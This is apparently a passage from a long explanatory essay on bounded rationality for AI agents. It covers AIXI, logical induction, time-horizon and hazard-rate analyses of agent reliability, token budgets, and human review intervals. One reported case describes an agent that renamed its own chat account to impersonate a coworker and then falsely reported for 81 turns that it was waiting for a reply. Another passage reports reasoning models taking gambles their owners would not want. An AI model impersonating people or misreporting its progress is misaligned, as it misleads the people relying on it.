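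The real sum has infinitely many terms, and AIXI is incomputable because no algorithm can determine which programs belong in it. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. An algorithm might still be useful if it kept revising its answer and eventually settled on the right one, even without any signal that it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no such algorithm exists for AIXI in its usual form. One obstacle is the difficulty of determining whether two actions are exactly equally good. The other is the way the usual definition values an infinite future. Such an algorithm does exist if that definition is changed and the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

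Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, searches through possible agents instead of possible worlds. It considers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Since a bad program could be chosen because its estimate is inflated, AIXItl uses only programs for which it finds a proof, up to some fixed length, that they never overestimate their reward. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the running time as on the order of 2^l · t steps per decision, after a single search for proofs at the start.

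This is impractical even for very short programs. With l = 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and one microsecond per program, a single decision would take about 40 million billion years. Each extra bit doubles the time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly concludes that brute-force approximations are more interesting in theory than in practice, because the computation they need grows very rapidly for linear gains in intelligence.

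AIXItl is also not bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense. It matches competitors that use time t but takes about 2^l times as long, and a different program might make better use of that time. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that the better goal would be an agent that runs in time t and is at least as intelligent as any other agent with the same time limit, and that such an agent may not exist.

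### Logical induction

AIXI and AIXItl both need far more computation than any real reasoner has. A more useful theory would describe sensible beliefs for a reasoner that has not finished computing. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose a patch passes all its tests, which is a logical consequence of its code. For an agent that knows the code, "1 + 1 = 2" then implies "the patch passes", so the agent must be as sure that the patch passes as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

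*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this demand with a weaker one. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents represents a belief of 70%. Every day a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means not ruled out by the theorems proved so far.

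For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a limited sum until the statement is proved, and then makes 50 cents a day forever. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number) can exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Each day their algorithm adds another trader to a list, limits how much each one can lose, and combines them all into a single trader, with less weight on those later in the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because every trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, at some price in between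 it does neither. The same requirement handles paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". It rules out traders that switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, which would leave no workable price.

In the long run, the price of every sentence converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1. Logical inductors also learn patterns long before deduction confirms them. If a simple program generates one theorem a day, each much harder to prove than the last, the price of each day's theorem on the day it appears still approaches $1 as the days go on. If a sequence of facts looks random to every efficient method, the prices approach the right frequency. The price of "this digit is a 7" for a distant digit of π therefore approaches 10 cents, which is a sensible answer to Savage's problem of how to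 bet on such a digit.

These results don't constrain prices much on any particular day. A logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for its first million days, because traders would make a large but finite profit and the definition forbids only unlimited profits. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a provable sentence's price to approach $1. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable sentence and every threshold below $1, a day after which the price stays above that threshold. One could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that falls below a threshold after the day given by the formula. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never converges to $1. But no algorithm can decide provability for theories rich enough to describe computer programs, so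 no such formula exists.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory provides no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take. Applying the theory to a deployed agent is even harder, because a logical inductor keeps learning forever, while a language model's weights usually stop changing after training. The theory gives a reason to expect that a reasoner which keeps learning will eventually correct any mistake that could be repeatedly revealed by a test that requires little computation, but a developer can't use it to determine whether today's model has corrected such a mistake.

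### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Along with each choice, the agent estimates the reward it will get. Its hypotheses are efficient programs that do the same, recommending an option and promising a reward. A rational agent in this theory meets two conditions:

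- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its total reward in these tests falls further and further short of what it promised.

Suppose each decision is between a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, 0 or 1, and a guaranteed 0.6. One simple hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed 0.6 and predicts a reward of exactly 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times, and from some point on it must estimate its reward as at least 0.6. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.6. If the agent cannot predict the digits,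 betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the guaranteed payment almost every time.

The same conditions resolve a problem that an ideal reasoner cannot solve. One option gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical consequences would know which option it was about to choose, and would then prefer the other. The bounded agent occasionally tries the second option, gets 0 each time, and learns to take the guaranteed 0.5 in almost all cases.

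Several agents are harder to predict than one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play each other, they can converge to any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, even in single-round games. So the theory, unlike the ideal model, gives no firm prediction of how the agents will play.

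The theory also assumes that mistakes do no lasting harm. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for deleting the customer's database, the agent has to keep trying this, though it can do so less and less often. This is acceptable if each decision involves a new database, but not if there is only one. The theory covers only the reward for the present decision, so a modeller cannot use it directly for long tasks whose early steps affect later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best use of ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

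### When every hypothesis is false

The guarantees for AIXI depend on the true environment being among its hypotheses. This assumption fails when the environment contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that although AIXI considers every program, its hypotheses do not include an environment that itself runs AIXI. Agents with less computation face the same problem in far more ordinary situations.

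*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the behaviour such agents settle into. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the evidence as well as any hypothesis it can consider. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of outcomes and the predicted one, averaged over the actions the agent takes. The agent's actions therefore affect which false hypothesis fits best.

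In one example, a seller with no costs can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2, the seller sells 34 units on average, for revenue of 68. At a price of 10, the seller sells 2 units on average, for revenue of 20. The seller correctly believes that average sales equal a − b × price for some a and b. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, but the seller considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5.

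A seller who always charges 2 observes average sales of 34, which only a = 40 and b = 3 fit. At those values, a price of 10 should sell 10 units and earn 100, so the seller raises the price. After the seller has charged 10 for a long time, average sales are 2, and every belief that fits this makes the lower price look better, so the seller can't settle on either price. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so both prices appear to earn 66.67. Average revenue is also 66.67, and the false model therefore costs this seller only 1.33 per period.

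An agent that acts on a false model can also produce evidence that seems to support it. An instructor might praise or criticise students whose performance varies at random from one attempt to the next. An unusually bad attempt is likely to be followed by a better one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and ends up criticising even some above-average performances. A coding agent could make the same mistake if it cleared a cache each time an unreliable test failed. The test would often pass on the next run, and the agent might conclude that clearing the cache had fixed it.

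More experience only makes the agent surer of the best false hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their proof assumes the agents consider only the current period's payoff, treat their environment as unchanging, and receive payoffs with small random disturbances. A deployed agent with fixed weights could meet such conditions only through what it learns in its context or notes.

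An agent with a false model can still make the ideal choice. For example, a worker may pay a progressive income tax but believe that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If the worker estimates this rate from how the tax bill changes with income, the estimate is right at the worker's actual income, and the worker chooses the ideal amount of effort. A worker who mistakes the average rate for the rate on the next dollar works too much, because the average rate is lower. To predict behaviour, a modeller therefore needs to know whether an agent's beliefs are wrong about the effect of doing slightly more or less, not just whether they are false.

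An agent may also hold a false belief because it never tries the action that would correct it. Showing the agent the results of actions it normally avoids can distinguish this case from a Berk-Nash equilibrium with a false model. If the agent's hypotheses include the truth, enough of the right evidence will correct the belief. Otherwise, the agent will move to another false hypothesis, as the seller does after each change of price.

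## Errors that add up over long tasks

An agent with ample memory and a correct model of its task can still fail because it occasionally makes a mistake, and a long task gives it more chances to make one. Suppose a coding agent has to edit many files in turn to move a program to a new database. It gets each edit right 99% of the time, one wrong edit ruins the result, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting all n edits right is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 edits, just under 50% for 69 and about 37% for 100. The idealised agent makes no such errors, so it finishes a task of any length.

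Small gains in reliability per step make a large difference. An agent that gets 99.5% of edits right can make about 138 edits before its chance of having made no errors falls to one half. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 edits without an error, it would have to get about 99.99% of edits right.

### A constant chance of failure

Real tasks rarely divide into steps of equal size, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. On the paper's 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a time horizon of 59 minutes.

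Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success on longer tasks. Ord suggested that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch, stays constant throughout a task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time horizon. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time at one hour succeeds 25% of the time at two hours and 12.5% at three. The time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive material, except that it counts minutes of human work rather than minutes on the clock. This explains how an agent can have an eight-hour horizon and still usually fail at sixteen hours of work, even if the work is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. It completes both only a quarter of the time.

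The formula also gives horizons for other success rates. The length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is h · ln p / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this comes to 19 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues had estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues had used a different curve, the log-logistic:

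S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Ord's curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted six agents about as well overall as a curve with two. Halving the hazard rate in Ord's curve doubles every horizon, which explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had been growing at almost the same pace, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard. It was about 50% at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would imply a rate of 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours.) The actual rate at 12 hours was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

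### A hazard that seems to fall

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When the shape parameter κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, but κ was below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

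The three shapes agree at the 50% horizon and differ everywhere else:

| Shape κ | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at twice the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 1/69 |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 84% | 35% | 6% | 1/1,160 |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 20% | 1/93,000 |

A lower κ makes an agent better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The curve for people gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours, in line with the data. But its last column implies that a person with a 1.5-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. This can't be right, so a curve fitted around the 50% point can't be relied on at the extremes.

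Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic estimate, and that the data don't show which is right.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Each task in METR's data has only one length, so the curve that gives a κ of 0.6 compares short tasks with different, longer ones. It therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes more dependable as it works, although this could happen if an agent that survives the early steps has understood the task.

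Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The coding agent has a constant hazard on both, with a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and half an hour on hard ones. Its average success rate is 55% at one hour, 38% at two and 25% at four. If all the tasks were alike, a constant hazard would lower the success rate from 55% to 30% and then 9%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the four-hour tasks the agent still completes are easy ones, which have a lower hazard. An analyst who saw only the averages would infer a falling hazard, although the agent's hazard never changes during a task.

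Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this can happen for a wide range of curves. Zhao gives each task its own difficulty Z and writes the chance of completing it as

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k is the shape within a task. If Z can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for every task length, then a Weibull curve with shape κ is compatible with every k from κ upwards. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore allows a hazard that falls during each task, stays constant or rises. The same holds for a log-logistic curve with β = 0.6. In one simulation with a constant hazard and tasks of varying difficulty, fitting a Weibull curve gave a κ of 0.53.

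No amount of data on success rates by task length can therefore determine the within-task hazard. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, but the 2026 revision treats the fitted shape as a property of the agents.

Company data show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard were constant and the tasks differed only in length, the second figure would be about 21%. But success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These differences could make success fall more slowly with task length even if the hazard stayed constant during each task.

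### What repeated runs add

Hägele and colleagues used repeated runs to separate bias from variance. Repeated runs can also help to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of completing each task, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time. At the same overall success rate, more agreement between runs of the same task means that the agent's chance of success varies more from task to task.

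In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 38% of the time, which is also the success rate of a single run at two hours. This is because, with a constant hazard, doing a task twice without failing is just as hard as doing one task of the same kind that is twice as long. For other shapes, squaring p gives

p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

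Averaging over all tasks then yields Zhao's shift formula:

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

Here m₂(t) is the chance that two runs of the same task of length t both succeed. An analyst can estimate k by finding the longer task length at which a single run has the same chance of success. That length is 2t if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 1.41t if the hazard rises during the task with k = 2, and 3.17t if it falls with k = 0.6.

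METR's data contain many repeated runs, and they agree unusually often. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, according to Zhao, that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao applied the shift formula to METR's two public releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of a hazard that falls during a task. For many of the leading models, the interval lay entirely below 1, which suggests that it rises:

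| Runs or tasks used | Leading models with a rising hazard, older release | Leading models with a rising hazard, newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimate of 1/k from different batches was 0.30. At that value, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed about as often as one run of a 74-minute task.

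Runs launched together may share a server fault or some other condition that makes their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task. The formula would count this agreement as evidence of a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this problem, but does not remove causes of agreement that persist across batches. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that decisions to rerun a task did not depend on the results, and that a log-logistic curve describes success by length. Random errors in the human times make a rising hazard harder to detect.

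The last row of the table is the main reason for caution. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when tasks with measured human times and tasks with only estimated times are analysed separately. Smaller samples can't fully explain this, because the median 1/k across all the models with enough data also moves towards 1, the value for a constant hazard. It rises from 0.66 in the full sample to 0.78 for measured times and 0.98 for estimated ones. Combining the two kinds of task may have created part of the original result.

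Even a correct estimate of k describes what happens within a task only if a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Otherwise, k above 1 may mean that longer tasks are disproportionately harder from the start. To distinguish these cases, Zhao proposes having agents repeatedly attempt the same task cut off at several lengths. Researchers could also deliberately insert errors and see whether the agents recover.

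### Linked errors and recovery

Treating errors as independent is also an assumption. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models three times each on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. With a simple scaffold, average success was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 51% on tasks that take 30 minutes to two hours. They conclude that success declines faster than it would if errors were independent, because an agent that has adopted a wrong idea tends to keep it.

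The paper's numbers support this conclusion only weakly. The paper treats one of these longer tasks as equivalent to four short ones, so a model that completes 75.8% of the short tasks should complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones. Qwen3 30B did worse, at 22%, but eight of the ten models did better than this baseline. Average success did not fall any further on tasks of more than two hours, where it was 52%.

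Persistent errors do harm by preventing recovery, but linked errors do not automatically make failure more likely. If the average error rate stays the same, linking errors concentrates them in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none. Suppose the coding agent gets whole blocks of ten edits right or wrong together, with 1% of blocks wrong. It then completes 100 edits without an error 90% of the time, compared with 37% when the errors are independent.

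To include recovery, suppose that a wrong edit no longer ruins the task for good. In each step, the agent goes off course with probability ε if it is on course, and returns with probability r if it is not. The chance that it is on course after n steps is

P(n) = r/(r + ε) + ε/(r + ε) · (1 − r − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1% and n = 100, this is 37% without recovery, 57% with r = 1% and 91% with r = 10%. After 1,000 steps, it is still 91% with r = 10%, but about 0.004% without recovery. For long tasks, the ability to notice and undo mistakes can therefore matter more than a somewhat lower error rate. However, the formula assumes that every mistake can be undone, which isn't true of some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

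Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of all runs. The systems responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action without correcting the false belief behind it.

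Wang and colleagues describe another run in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

This study can't show how often agents recover, because the sample excludes runs in which they recovered and succeeded. The AI model Claude did the annotation, and its reliability was not checked against human annotators. However, in 59% of the cases that could be compared, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of an existing human label. Some failures also don't come from an agent's reasoning. In one part of the original data, 26 of 58 failed runs ended when a content filter stopped the controlling agent, and in 25 of these the surrounding software submitted an answer that no agent had given.

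The errors began at a median of 18% of the way through the run. If an agent had a constant hazard and succeeded half the time, the median first error in its failed runs would come at 42%. A falling hazard could explain the difference, but so could very hard tasks, since a constant hazard also gives a median of 18% for an agent that succeeds only about 2% of the time. An agent that spends 81 turns waiting also lengthens its run, so its original mistake appears earlier as a share of the total.

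Khanal and colleagues also found more early failures on longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. The researchers attribute this to linked errors, but failing at the first part suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning. The effect of length also varied by type of task. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where work that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls.

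In tests by Khanal and colleagues, adding a memory scratchpad did not help any of the ten models on tasks of 30 minutes or more, and it made six worse. The scaffold added the scratchpad's contents to every prompt, so an agent could use its notes to check its current beliefs. But the notes used up steps and context, and an agent can read back a false belief as easily as a true one.

### From a 50% horizon to 99% reliability

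Time horizons have grown quickly since Ord proposed the constant hazard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Progress on less checkable work is harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

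Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people normally vary, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is much more certain than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

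Many uses require far more than 50% reliability, and here the choice of curve dominates the estimate. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the curves give the following 99% horizons:

| Curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 16 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.67 (Zhao's estimate for GPT-5.2) | 1.6 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.4 minutes |

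None of these figures is a measurement. They also fall in or just below a range where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between the two to take any shape, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, agents' success rate barely changes across that range, and a small error in the estimated rate can move the 99% horizon from one end to the other.

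The disagreement matters less for forecasts of when agents will reach a given reliability. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, a constant hazard implies that the 99% horizon will reach 27 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did, while the Weibull curve implies about 37 months. The 17-fold difference between the two estimates then amounts to roughly 15 months.

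A developer who needs 99% reliability today should measure it on tasks of the intended length. Ruling out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence would take 299 successes in a row. Each should be on a different task drawn from the work the agent will do, because repeating one easy task would show very little about how the agent performs on others.

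## Budgets, approvals and other frictions outside the agent

A reliable agent can still fall short of the ideal because it runs out of tokens or has to wait for a person to approve the next step. Because these frictions don't change how well the agent reasons, a modeller can keep the idealised agent and change the problem it has to solve.

### A cap on average use

A constrained Markov decision process extends an ordinary one with a function C(s, a), which gives the amount of some resource, such as tokens, money or a reviewer's time, that action a uses in state s. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping expected resource use at or below a cap B. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

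The Bellman equation is not enough here, because what the agent can afford in one state depends on what it spends in the others. The usual method is to solve for how often each action occurs. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by γ. The problem is then to

maximise Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a) ≤ B

and, for every state s′, Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a)

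where no x is negative and μ(s′) is the probability that the task starts in s′. The last condition makes the visits add up, since the agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there. Every line is a weighted sum of the x's, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In each state, the agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to its x.

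Suppose a coding agent can repair a bug with a quick method worth 5 that uses 1 unit of budget, or a careful method worth 10 that uses 4. It may use 2 units per run on average. If it chooses the careful method in a share p of runs, it uses 1 + 3p units and earns 5 + 5p. The cap allows p = 1/3, so the agent earns 6.67. One more unit would raise p by another third and earnings by 1.67, which is the shadow price of the budget. If the agent may also skip a bug, earning and using nothing, the shadow price depends on the budget as follows:

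| Average budget per run | Best plan | Shadow price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Skip some bugs and use the quick method on the rest | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | Mix the quick and careful methods | 1.67 |
| Above 4 | Always use the careful method | 0 |

A charge per unit, like the one on thinking, would affect the agent's choice differently from the cap. At a charge of 1.67, both methods are worth 3.33, so the agent is indifferent between them. It always chooses the careful method if the charge is slightly lower and the quick method if it is slightly higher.

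Noisy choice could also produce the one-third mix. An experimenter can distinguish a budget cap from noise by raising the average budget to 3. An agent working within the cap will then use the careful method two thirds of the time, while one choosing at random has no reason to change.

### When the budget is a hard cut-off

Under the best plan, a third of runs use 4 units, twice the average budget. This works if the runs share an account, because three runs with 6 units between them can include one careful repair and two quick ones. But if the software stops every run at 2 units, the careful method never finishes. An agent that kept to the one-third mix would then earn only 3.33, while one that used the quick method every time would earn 5, the most possible under this limit. Raising the limit to 3 units would gain nothing, but raising it to 4 would gain 5.

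To model a hard limit, we can make the remaining budget b part of the state:

V(s, b) = max over a with C(s, a) ≤ b of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b − C(s, a)) ]

This is an ordinary Markov decision process again, but it has a separate copy of every state for each possible level of the budget.

A hard budget limit also affects whether an agent should take risks when it doesn't know how much of the budget an action will use. Suppose one repair method always uses 3 units, and another uses 1 or 5 with equal probability. With 2 units left, only the unpredictable method can finish the repair. With 4 units left, the predictable method always finishes and the other finishes half the time. The agent should therefore choose the unpredictable method in the first case and the predictable one in the second, although both use 3 units on average.

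In practice, an agent can exceed its token limit. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that software learns how many tokens a model call has used only when the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but cannot stop the current one. In one of their trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

### Agents that can go bankrupt

Sometimes the budget depends on how well the agent performs. A trading agent, for example, loses capital when its trades go wrong and has to stop when none is left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a "survival bandit", in which each reward or loss changes the agent's budget and the process ends permanently if the budget reaches zero.

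Under this rule, the agent cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores any loss beyond that amount, which encourages gambling. But bankruptcy also ends all future earnings, which encourages caution.

In one example, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each of three rounds. The silver coin always adds $1. The gold coin adds or subtracts $10 with equal probability. Without the bankruptcy rule, the agent would always choose silver, because gold gains nothing on average. With the rule, and if the agent plays optimally after the first round, the expected final budget is $6.875 for choosing gold first and $6.50 for choosing silver first. Over ten rounds, choosing silver first is better, by $11 to $10, because an early bankruptcy makes the agent miss many more rounds.

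The agent's owner may have to pay the losses that the agent ignores, and a heavier penalty may not solve the problem. In the last round, an agent with $1 left would finish with an average of $5.50 if it chose gold and $2 if it chose silver, even if gold could lose $1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the owner should instead reward an action that cannot lead to the bad outcome, if such an action exists. In this example, the owner would have to raise the payment for silver above $4.50.

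The researchers also described the coin game to five language models. When allowed plenty of reasoning, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the three-round game. When told to think as little as possible, they chose silver, as did the two models without reasoning. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a statistical test, but the result raises the possibility that better reasoning makes an agent take gambles its owner would not want.

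Some of the same researchers recommend limiting agents on purpose. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that systems of restricted agents would be safer than a single powerful one. The restrictions can be hard, such as a fixed budget or a permission system, or soft, such as a penalty for using resources. However, the coin game shows that a hard budget can also make an agent more reckless, though this applies mainly to agents whose losses come out of their own budget. A coding agent does not lose tokens when it submits a bad patch, so a token limit affects its attitude to risk mainly through uncertainty about how many tokens an action will use.

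### What a larger budget buys

Ye and Tan gave an AI model the same 50 logic puzzles under three settings:

| Setting | Time limit | Average reasoning tokens | Timed out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (no extended reasoning) | 30 seconds | 0 | 26% | 70% |
| Economical (low reasoning effort) | 60 seconds | 718 | 14% | 76% |
| Balanced (medium reasoning effort) | 90 seconds | 1,519 | 10% | 86% |

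The difference between 70% and 86% is eight puzzles, with a p-value of about 0.05. The settings also changed reasoning effort and the time limit together. Assuming every time-out was counted as a failure, the model solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished in the urgent setting, 38 of 43 in the economical one and 43 of 45 in the balanced one. Most of the difference came from unfinished puzzles, which suggests that the cut-off mattered more than the quality of the reasoning. However, the unfinished puzzles may also have been the hardest.

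Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, come closer to measuring a shadow price. They tested coding agents on 40 software repairs with limits of 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, using 240 runs for each combination of agent and limit. An agent that started work directly succeeded in 59.6% of runs at both limits. An agent that first had to write a plan without seeing the bug report succeeded in 36.2% of runs at the lower limit and 51.2% at the higher one, while the share of its runs that hit the limit fell from 46.2% to 0.8%. On average, an extra thousand tokens raised the planning agent's success rate by about 1.25 percentage points and the direct agent's by nothing. The direct agent usually had tokens to spare, so a larger budget would not have fixed most of its failures.

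Planning was much more useful when the planner could see the bug report. In a separate set of runs, this planner succeeded 45.6% of the time at the lower limit, against 55.4% for the direct agent. At the higher limit, it succeeded 82.5% of the time, against 52.9%. Bounded optimality would lead us to expect this, since the best program for a small budget need not be best for a larger one. These results may not extend to other software, because 35 of the 40 tasks came from one project, Django, and the study included only tasks that the direct agent had solved at least once in earlier trials. The study also ran the two limits in separate batches.

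### How often should a person check?

Approvals cost time, but they can also stop errors from adding up. Suppose a coding agent gets each edit right 99% of the time, and a reviewer checks its work after every m edits. The reviewer catches every error and makes the agent redo any faulty batch from the start. If each check takes as long as k edits, the average time per correct edit is

(m + k) / (m · 0.99^m)

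With k = 5, this is 6.06 if the reviewer checks every edit, 1.53 if they check every 20 edits, and 2.87 if they check only once, after 100. Checking every 20 edits is best, and halving the agent's error rate raises the best interval only to 29. Under these assumptions, even with the best approval rule, the agent's unsupervised stretches grow more slowly than its reliability, so their length is a poor measure of its ability.

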